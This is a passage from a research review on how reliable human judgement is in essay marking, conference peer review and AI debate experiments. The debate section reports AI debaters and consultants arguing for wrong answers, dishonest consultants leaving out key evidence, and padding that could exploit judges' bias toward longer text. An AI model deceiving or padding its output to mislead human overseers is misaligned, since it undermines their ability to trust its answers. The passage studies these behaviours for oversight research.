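Severity can also vary with the criterion or the candidate, which is called pattern noise. In Brown's study, the teachers were harsher on grammar and fluency and the industry raters on pronunciation, although the two groups were equally severe overall. Husbands (1976) had 11 social scientists mark 15 undergraduate essays and found some evidence that marks depended on how the essay's ideological position compared with the examiner's. An exam board can correct for a consistently severe examiner by adding the same number of marks to every script, but this doesn't remove a bias against candidates whose politics the examiner dislikes.

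### How closely two examiners agree

Most marking studies report the correlation between two examiners' marks. It is 1 if their marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It is unaffected by one examiner marking consistently more harshly than the other. The correlations that Meadows and Billington collected vary widely. For pairs of examiners marking university history scripts, Hartog and Rhodes (1936) found correlations from −0.41 to 0.85, with an average of 0.44. For mathematics, with six examiners and 23 scripts, the average was 0.96. Akeju (1972) had ten examiners mark the same 100 English compositions from West Africa, and their correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

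Murphy's studies from the late 1970s are closer to ordinary exam conditions. Senior examiners re-marked the work of about 200 candidates in each subject. The correlations between their marks and the original marks were 0.73, 0.85 and 0.76 on three English papers at A level (the exams that English pupils take at 18). On mathematics papers they were between 0.98 and 1.00. The correlation for the whole English A level was 0.91, higher than for any of its papers, because errors on different papers partly cancel.

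Mathematics and English differ in more than answer length. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (Dhawan and Bramley, 2013) made a fairer comparison by matching four exam papers that included long answers with four short-answer papers worth the same number of marks. The exam board had slipped "seed" scripts into each examiner's on-screen pile, and a senior panel had already agreed a "definitive" mark for each one. Each paper had 10 to 23 seed scripts and 11 to 41 examiners. The table lists the essay paper's figure first and the short-answer paper's second.

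| Pair | Marks available | Standard deviation of differences from the definitive mark | Within one mark of it | Candidates who would keep their grade with another examiner (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 7.4 / 2.0 | 23% / 60% | 44.5% / 82.0% |
| 2 | 60 | 3.7 / 1.2 | 37% / 83% | 56.2% / 83.8% |
| 3 | 60 | 3.5 / 0.8 | 37% / 96% | 54.2% / 88.7% |
| 4 | 60 | 3.8 / 1.1 | 34% / 84% | 54.5% / 86.6% |

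The essay examiners weren't especially harsh or lenient as a group, but their marks were three to five times as spread out as those on the other papers. The type of question seems to matter more than the examiner, because examiners marked one-mark questions about as accurately on the essay papers as on the others. Marks can also correlate strongly even when many grades would change. On Pair 2's essay paper, two examiners' marks typically correlated at 0.94, but only 56% of candidates would have kept their grade, because each grade was about four marks wide.

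Dhawan and Bramley's data included no English or history papers, where one would expect the most disagreement. *Marking consistency studies*, by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, covered both subjects. For each of 23 papers, up to eight examiners marked the same 100 scripts, and their marks were compared with those of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. The standard deviation of the differences was about 2% of the available marks in mathematics, 4% in biology, 9–14% in English literature exams taken at 16, and 10–15% in first-year A-level history. With a standard deviation of 15%, about a third of the marks on a 100-mark paper would differ from the principal examiner's by at least 15 marks.

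These figures probably overstate the problem slightly, since nobody's grade depended on the marking and spreads were about a quarter smaller in the exam boards' own monitoring. On the other hand, Holmes and colleagues had already excluded the examiners whose marking the principal examiners rated as problematic. Seniority helped only slightly. Team leaders' marks differed from the principal examiner's by 6.6% on average, compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners, a gap about as small as the one between expert and lay debate judges.

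### The same examiner, months later

Some of this disagreement could come from stable differences in what examiners value, and some from random variation in how the same examiner marks on different occasions. A few studies have separated the two by having people mark the same essays again after a long gap.

In Eells (1930), one of the studies in Meadows and Billington, 61 teachers marked two history and two geography essays, then marked them again eleven weeks later. The correlation between the teachers' first and second marks, calculated separately for each essay, averaged only 0.37. So a little over a third of the variation between teachers marking the same essay came from stable differences in how generously they marked it, and the rest was occasion noise. McNamara and Madaus (1969) similarly found that examiners for the Irish school-leaving exam agreed with their own earlier marks no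 better than with each other's.

White (1984) hid two essays in a very large batch at California State University and had the same readers score them a year apart on a six-point scale. The two scores were identical 20% of the time, within one point 58% of the time, and within two points 83% of the time. Random scoring would have produced 17%, 44% and 67%. A one-point difference could change the result, because a 3 was a fail and a 4 was a pass. The study used only two essays, so it isn't much evidence about readers in general.

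An examiner's severity seems to be steadier than their opinion of a particular essay, although the evidence conflicts. Lunz and O'Neil (1997) found that most judges kept much the same severity over ten years of exams. But when Congdon and McQueen (2000) had 16 examiners mark writing for a week, ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to short answers on American school tests. Each score was compared with an expert's. The raters' overall accuracy didn't change over time, but individuals' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. Experience and education didn't predict accuracy.

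### How many candidates get the wrong grade

A reliability of 0.9 sounds excellent, but it can leave a lot of people with the wrong grade. Classical test theory, the standard model of exam marks, treats each mark as the candidate's true mark plus a random error. The size of the error follows from the reliability:

standard deviation of the errors = √(1 − reliability) × standard deviation of the marks

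Suppose the marks have a standard deviation of 15 and each grade covers ten marks. With a reliability of 0.96, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 × 15 = 3 marks. If they follow a bell curve, the average error is about 2.4 marks in one direction or the other. An error of +2.4 moves every candidate within 2.4 marks of the next boundary into the grade above. If true marks are evenly distributed within each grade, that is 24% of candidates, and an error of −2.4 moves 24% into the grade below. About 24% of candidates therefore get the wrong grade. The same calculation for other reliabilities gives:

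| Reliability | Standard deviation of the errors | Wrong grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 marks | 53% |
| 0.91 | 4.5 marks | 35% |
| 0.96 | 3 marks | 24% |
| 0.99 | 1.5 marks | 12% |

In Murphy's data, a single English paper typically has a reliability of 0.75, and the whole A level has a reliability of 0.91. The table leaves out the top and bottom grades, where an error in one direction can't change the grade, so the share of candidates given the wrong grade in a real exam would be somewhat lower. That share also depends on how many marks each grade covers. If each grade covered 20 marks, only 12% of candidates would get the wrong grade at a reliability of 0.96.

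Real exams show a similar range. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marks from the English exam boards' monitoring to estimate the probability that a candidate gets the grade senior examiners would have given. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. Most of the errors are therefore small and affect candidates near a boundary. A debate verdict has only one boundary, so this kind of error should matter most in debates that are nearly even.

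### Names, handwriting, length and the previous essay

Pierson proposed an experiment for debating in which the same speech is attributed to a man or a woman. Experimenters can easily do the same with essays by changing the name at the top. Most of the experiments below come from Meadows and Billington, who usually report the direction of an effect but not its size in marks.

Goddard-Spear (1984) found that science teachers gave the same work higher ratings when they thought a boy had written it. In a Scottish Examination Board experiment (1992), examiners gave history scripts higher marks under girls' names, but sex and ethnicity made no significant difference to marks in English. Baird varied both the names and the apparent sex of the handwriting on 30 A-level scripts in chemistry and English literature and found no consistent effect. Together, these studies show no consistent preference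 for either sex. Sex bias may depend on how vague the marking criteria are. Lenney, Mitchell and Browning (1983) found that female students rated women's work below men's when the criteria were vague, but not when they were clear.

Hiding candidates' names sometimes appears to help. When University College, Cardiff introduced anonymous marking, the share of women in its English department who got good degrees rose from 27% to 47%, while the share of men fell from 45% to 42%. Over the next three years, the figures were 50% for women and 61% for men, so some of the initial change may have been coincidence. Anonymity is also imperfect with handwritten scripts, because examiners in Baird's research correctly guessed the candidate's sex from the handwriting 75% of the time.

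The evidence on ethnicity is thinner. In Babad (1980), the grade a worksheet received depended partly on whether the child was supposedly European or Moroccan, but the graders weren't teachers. Fajardo (1985) found that American teachers rated essays higher when they believed the writer was black, especially if the essay was of middling quality, which is the opposite of the expected bias.

Good handwriting raised marks in experiments from the 1920s to the 1970s, most of them with schoolteachers. In Markham (1976), 45 teachers and 36 student teachers gave neater papers higher scores regardless of content. But Massey (1983) and Baird found no such effect among experienced A-level examiners, and legibility didn't influence the four expert raters in Craig (2001). Craig's raters did give typed essays lower scores than handwritten ones, as raters had in several other studies.

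Examiners, including experienced ones, give longer essays higher marks. In Massey's study, marks were unrelated to neatness but rose with length and with the number of quotations. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes length as a strong influence on judgements of quality. Researchers dispute whether this influence is a bias. A candidate who knows more can usually write more, so a correlation between length and marks doesn't show that examiners reward padding. Showing that would require padding an essay and seeing whether its mark rose.

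The best replicated of these effects is contrast with the previous scripts. Hales and Tokar (1975) found that student teachers gave average essays significantly lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) repeated the result with the control groups that earlier experiments had lacked, and Spear found the same effect in science reports after only two contrasting pieces of work. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove it with detailed marking criteria, warnings to markers, and model essays. None of these worked, although in some of their experiments the effect faded after markers had read several essays.

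Outside the laboratory, the effect may be reversed. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, studied a high-stakes exam in China and found that scores moved towards the score of the previous essay, though less so with experienced raters. The difference may arise because laboratory experiments usually put a block of very good or very bad essays before the one being studied, which real examiners rarely encounter. We can fairly safely conclude that the previous essay affects the mark, but not that a good one always lowers it.

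Examiners seem to be least reliable when marking middling essays. Contrast effects were larger for average essays than for good or poor ones, as was the bias Fajardo found. When Valentine (1932) had 13 student teachers mark 17 essays, ten put the same essay first and seven put the same one last, but they disagreed widely about those in between. Examiners can usually recognise an excellent essay, but when they are less sure of an essay's quality, other things can influence them more.

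### Whose mark is the true one?

All of these error rates depend on comparison with a correct mark, and essays don't have one. Tisi and colleagues note that researchers instead use either a senior examiner's mark or an average of several people's marks. They add that lower agreement on essays may partly reflect legitimate differences of opinion.

The choice of reference mark can matter a great deal for a particular script. On one essay script in Dhawan and Bramley, almost every examiner gave a lower mark than the senior panel's definitive one. Either those examiners missed something or the panel was wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the marks. Dhawan and Bramley also replaced the definitive marks with the mark that examiners most often gave to each answer. On the paper with the most disagreement, the standard deviation of the differences between examiners' marks and the reference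 marks fell only from 7.4 to 6.5, so odd decisions by the senior panel don't explain most of the disagreement.

This is also why people can draw such different conclusions from the same data. The Higher Education Policy Institute article *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* treats the senior examiner's mark as the right one. Rhead and colleagues object that several marks may be legitimate for the same answer, and that counting all of them as correct would raise their figures. Both readings are reasonable, but "wrong" is a strong word for a grade that another competent examiner would defend.

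Two judges who disagree about a fact can't both be right, but examiners can legitimately disagree about the quality of an essay. Disagreement between examiners may therefore overstate their error. It can also understate it, because the average mark includes any bias that all the examiners share, such as overvaluing length.

Low reliability also limits how valid marks can be. In classical test theory, the correlation between marks and what they are meant to measure can't exceed the square root of the marks' reliability. For the history examiners, whose marks had an average correlation of 0.44, the limit is 0.66, and the actual figure could be much lower.

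Judges of factual disputes may not do as well as examiners marking short answers. Both deal with questions that have a right answer, but the examiners have a mark scheme that contains it and the judges don't. The comparison is more reasonable if the debaters narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check, such as whether a sentence appears in a document. If the judge still has to decide which of two long arguments is stronger, the figures for essay marking are probably the better guide.

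## What happens when two committees review the same paper

Essay examiners usually work alone, while a paper submitted to a scientific conference gets several expert readers. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at least three researchers review and score each paper. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers, recommends whether to accept it. These decisions should be consistent if expertise, several opinions and a chance to answer criticism make judgements consistent.

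NeurIPS has run two experiments in which two independent committees reviewed the same papers. Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery*, a study of noise in peer review, that nobody else has directly measured how often rerunning the review process would change a conference's decisions.

### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the conference's programme in 2014, ran the first experiment. They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the necessary subjects. The reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

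| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. But committee 1 accepted 25.9% and committee 2 accepted 26.5%, so by chance they would have agreed on 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 61.3% of papers. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. Individual experienced debate judges had a kappa of 0.34 when comparing teams that were all very strong. The comparison is rough, but committees with three or more reviewers, author replies and discussion evidently don't agree much more than those judges did.

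Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The actual figure was 26%, close to both predictions. The same disagreement meant that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which other researchers found more striking.

### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers, and researchers often complained that its reviewing had become noisier. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They again duplicated a random 10% of papers, but this time none of the committees knew. Of the 882 papers still under review when authors saw their first reviews, both committees accepted 99, both rejected 462,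 and only one accepted 203. Authors withdrew the other 118.

The committees therefore disagreed on 23.0% of papers, with a kappa of 0.34. Excluding the withdrawn papers, on which no committee made a decision, raises the disagreement to 26.6% and lowers kappa to 0.31. Either way, reviewing was about as noisy as in 2014.

The authors knew they had two sets of reviews to answer, and some put more effort into the copy that was doing better. This could have increased the disagreement between the committees. In 50 cases, authors replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores, but the conference accepted just two of those papers, so these cases can't explain much of the disagreement.

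Agreement within a committee did not reliably predict what another committee would decide. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers. Huang reports that Kargaran and colleagues studied ICLR, another machine learning conference, and found that disagreement among a paper's own reviewers fell by about 9–10% after the authors replied. Discussion seems to bring reviewers closer to each other, but not much closer to what a different group would have said.

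### Why half of the accepted papers would change

It may seem odd that committees can agree on three-quarters of all papers and only half of the accepted ones. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers and they disagree on a share d, then half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. As a share of the first committee's acceptances, that is:

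accepted papers that a rerun would reject = d / (2a)

In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of submissions and the acceptance rate was 22.7%, so 51% of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. If the conference had accepted half of its submissions with the same disagreement rate, only 23% of the accepted papers would have changed.

In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. But there were more than three times as many rejected papers as accepted ones, so this was enough to fill half of the other committee's programme.

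Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened with stricter or looser standards. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights" and presents the rest as posters. Area chairs could mark decisions they wouldn't mind moving up or down. The last column below shows what would happen if both committees chose papers at random.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | If both chose at random |
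|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except posters marked as movable down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Also rejected papers marked as movable up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Under the strictest standard, the committees would have accepted 29 and 25 papers and agreed on only three, which is not much better than a lottery. This may be partly because area chairs also chose talks and spotlights for their interest to a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste than whether a paper is good enough to publish.

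The same thing happens when judges look for rare problems. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If we count all 882 papers, the committees agreed about 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.11. A judge who has to pick out the few AI answers with a serious fault faces a similar difficulty. This matters less in a debate where both sides are equally likely to be right, because neither verdict is rare.

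### Separating the paper from the reviewer

Cortes and Lawrence also asked how much of a score depends on the paper and how much on who reviews it. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's offset + reviewer's opinion of this paper

The offset is level noise, or severity, and the opinion is mostly pattern noise. The model can separate them because each paper had several reviewers and most reviewers had about four papers. For instance, if a usually generous reviewer gives a 4 to a paper that everyone else liked, the model attributes the low score mainly to that reviewer's opinion of the paper.

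The model, fitted to about 6,000 scores, gave variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for opinion. Severity therefore accounted for about 9% of the total. The conference routinely removed it before using the scores, and almost exactly half of the remaining variance was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but the model can't separate considered opinions from careless readings. No individual reviewer assessed the same paper twice, so this half also includes occasion noise. The "quality" half similarly contains anything reviewers have in common, including shared biases.

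Half may also be an underestimate. If the model is right, averages of three reviewers' scores should correlate between committees at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, because averaging removes some of the noise. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two individual reviewers. When they simulated committees of three, the second committee accepted about 62% of the papers the first had accepted, compared with about half in the experiment. They attribute the gap to chance, which was reasonable at the time because their range for the true figure was 38–64%. But in the larger 2021 experiment the figure was 49%, with a range of 43–55% according to Huang, even though papers that year usually had four reviewers.

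Real committees are therefore probably noisier than this model implies. Huang built a similar model from 134,912 ICLR reviews and found the same thing. That model predicted that committees of four would disagree on 21.9% of papers under conditions like those at NeurIPS in 2021, where the real figure was 26.6%. Treating area chairs' decisions as partly random raised the prediction to 25.7%, so area chairs may account for some of the missing noise. The model may also underestimate noise because reviewers who have read each other's reviews converge, and the model treats their agreement as a sign of quality.

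Huang estimates that ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers each year from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. These estimates are probably a little low, given how the model did on NeurIPS. Increasing the reviewers from two to four reduced the estimated disagreement by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few very famous papers wouldn't dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores were essentially useless for predicting citations. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad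 at identifying good ones.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The conference chose the accepted papers largely by their scores, so those scores cover a narrow range, which alone would shrink any correlation. A correlation of 0.22 is also small, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper got more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence found only just over half of the rejected papers, and the missing ones may well have been the weakest.

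Citations are a questionable measure of quality too. They don't reflect use in industry or public policy, and a correct but unexciting proof may attract few of them. Reviewers were also supposed to judge rigour and clarity, not just likely influence. But when the conference asked them separately whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers correlated at only 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers get more citations. If so, a judge's confidence may partly reflect how easy an argument is to follow.

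The citation data suggest that small score differences between accepted papers mean very little. They can't show how often reviewers misjudged whether a paper's claims were true, which is the kind of error that matters most in AI debate.

### Taste, noise and missed errors

One objection to these figures is that some of the disagreement is legitimate, as it is with essay marks. Two people can understand a paper equally well and disagree about whether a new idea makes up for a weak experiment. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when the 2021 organisers asked them to rank their joint papers.

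The organisers showed area chairs, and the senior area chairs above them, the other committee's reviews of papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where an area chair had marked the decision as one that could easily change, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

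This supports the objection only in part. If a committee accepts a borderline paper because it happens to feel generous, that is noise, even if nobody disagrees about the paper's merits. The fact that 45% stood by their decisions is better evidence of real differences in judgement, though it may also show that people dislike admitting mistakes. The organisers received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers, and heard from both committees about 18.

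Other disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say what share of the disagreements were of this kind, and the disagreement rate doesn't include flaws that both committees missed. Missed errors may be common. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

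The 23% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often peer reviewers are wrong. Differences in taste would matter less in a debate about a factual question, but missed errors would matter just as much. An opposing debater could point out errors the judge missed, whereas a conference reviewer gets that help only if another reviewer notices them.

Cortes and Lawrence also defend some inconsistency on the grounds that it is better for committees to make different mistakes, because a mistake that every committee makes would keep a whole type of paper out. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared in other venues, many of them prestigious.

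### Who wrote it

The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly divided their reviewers into two groups and gave each paper two reviewers from each. Only the "single-blind" group could see the authors' names and affiliations; the other group was "double-blind". *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive review from a double-blind reviewer would have about a 35% chance from a single-blind one if it had a famous author or came from a top university, and about 41% if it came from a top company.

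For papers with a female author, the multiplier was 0.78, which was not statistically significant. It became significant only when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with results from earlier experiments.

Authors' names may not have caused the whole difference. Reviewers had asked for papers they wanted to review, and those who could see the names preferred papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in the papers they received. *The role of author identities in peer review* also mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

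A finance journal avoided this problem by inviting 3,299 researchers to review the same paper. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institution. In the main comparison, reviewers agreed to take part before seeing any name, then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, report these results from 313 reviews:

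| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

These are large differences for identical text. Considering an author's record can be rational, since a Nobel laureate's paper may be more likely to be right in ways that are hard to check. But reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the paper itself. This looks like the halo effect that also affects essay examiners.

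This result comes from reviews of a single paper, though, and few authors are as famous as Smith. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who still agreed to review were more lenient, and the disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Smaller differences in status probably matter less. A randomised study across several disciplines, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, reached the conclusion in its title.

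An earlier and more notorious experiment shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals detected three and rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. If unbiased reviewers would have rejected three-quarters of the papers, which is plausible for selective journals, they would reject at least eight out of nine about 30% of the time.

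### Longer text looks better

Longer essays get higher marks, but the essay-marking studies couldn't show whether examiners reward padding. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested whether padding raises the ratings of peer reviews. They took ten reviews of NeurIPS 2022 papers and padded them by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out answers from the multiple-choice questions. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

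The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals scored 3.73. If one rating of a padded review and one rating of its original were picked at random, the padded version had a 64% chance of scoring higher, with ties split equally. The effect was strongest when people rated whether the review covered everything it should, even though the padding covered nothing new. The effect was only a little smaller for area chairs, whose job includes assessing reviews.

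The raters may have read less carefully than usual because they hadn't reviewed the papers themselves and their ratings had no consequences. If judges of AI debates share this bias, debaters could exploit it with almost no effort.

Goldberg and colleagues also compared pairs of reviews that were similar in length and had been rated about equally by other people. Authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it. Evaluating reviews was about as noisy as evaluating papers. When two people compared the same two reviews and neither rated them equal, they disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time.

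### Reviewers who use AI

By 2026, many reviewers were using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. ICML, another large machine learning conference, tested that year whether this affects reviews. Its permissive policy let reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate papers. Its conservative policy banned any use of them. The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 10% to the conservative one.

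Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, or in average scores, which were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. Adjusting for length removed about half of this advantage, which fits Goldberg and colleagues' result.

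The experiment compared policies more than it compared reviews with and without AI. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. Average scores also can't show whether AI makes reviewing less noisy, because they could stay the same even if AI changed how often reviewers agreed.

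AI systems that review papers on their own agree more than people do, according to *APRES* (2026). It compared the agreement between different language models, and between two runs of the same model, with the agreement between the 2021 NeurIPS committees. *APRES* treats the result as evidence that the models provide a stable signal, but consistent judges can still share a bias, and running the same model twice would be especially unlikely to reveal one.

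## How accurate and well calibrated human judges of AI debates are

Unlike essay marking and peer review, experiments on AI debate use questions with known correct answers, so researchers can measure how often judges are right. Human judges in these experiments have been right 58% to 88% of the time after a debate. Much of this variation seems to depend on what the judges believed beforehand and what they could check.

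### Judges who could read the text

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Human writers argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, quoting short passages as evidence, and other writers then argued against each case. The 16 judges, the better-performing half of an initial group of 32, had up to five minutes per judgement and could consult the text. In the comparison condition, they saw the text and the quotations but no arguments.

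Judges could also abstain. When they answered, they were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the figure was 83% in both conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant. An earlier study by the same group, with one argument per side and no counter-arguments, also found no benefit from the arguments.

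Arguments seemed to affect judges' confidence. With only a weak incentive to abstain, judges were more often confidently wrong when they had read arguments than when they hadn't. They were also more confident in general than the researchers had expected, so the researchers changed the incentives.

These results suggest that a persuasive case for each side adds little once a judge has the relevant evidence. They don't show that debate is useless to someone who lacks that evidence, because the judges could look at the text themselves and both conditions included the quotations, which the earlier study had found to improve accuracy.

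### Judges who could not

Michael and colleagues let debaters read a science-fiction story but showed the judge only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The software highlighted these passages so that the judge knew they were genuine. Because the stories were fictional, general knowledge did not help the judge. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

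The same 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, served as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The researchers estimate that perfect judges would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed or ambiguous.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and an opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the adviser is lying. Judges were right more often when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

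Debaters contributed to some of the wrong verdicts. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. A debate could have more than one of these problems. The same judge might therefore be more or less accurate with different debaters.

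Some judges may be much better than others. Two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, which is what Irving and Askell hoped for from "superjudges". Luck could account for some of this, because a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, and these two were the best of a larger group.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the hidden-story design with better AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The last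 figure is above chance presumably because some wrong answers look implausible even to someone who hasn't read the story.

This was close to the accuracy of people who can read the whole story, which Khan and colleagues put at 89% or a little higher. Surprisingly, letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy, even though questions should help judges resolve their doubts. When judges were wrong, the most common reason was again that the honest debater made a weak case, usually because it chose poor quotations.

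Verified quotations seem to account for much of judges' accuracy. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could quote but not argue. This fits the null result from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges had the quotations in both conditions. Quotations aren't enough on their own, though, because a dishonest consultant can leave out a key passage that an opponent in a debate could quote. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than human debaters, but in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

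### Judges who already had an opinion

Most people already have some opinion about a real dispute. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

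Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy, which Rahman and colleagues emphasise, was much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 percentage points) than among sceptics (4.7) because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. A test of whether the protocol's effect depended on belief was not significant (p = .13). The study therefore gives little reason to think that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

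Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and "mirror" molecules. Participants from the recruitment site Prolific first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. The study called those who chose the true statement "grounded" judges and those who chose the false one "erroneous" judges. All participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so what they learned from one could not affect their judgment of another.

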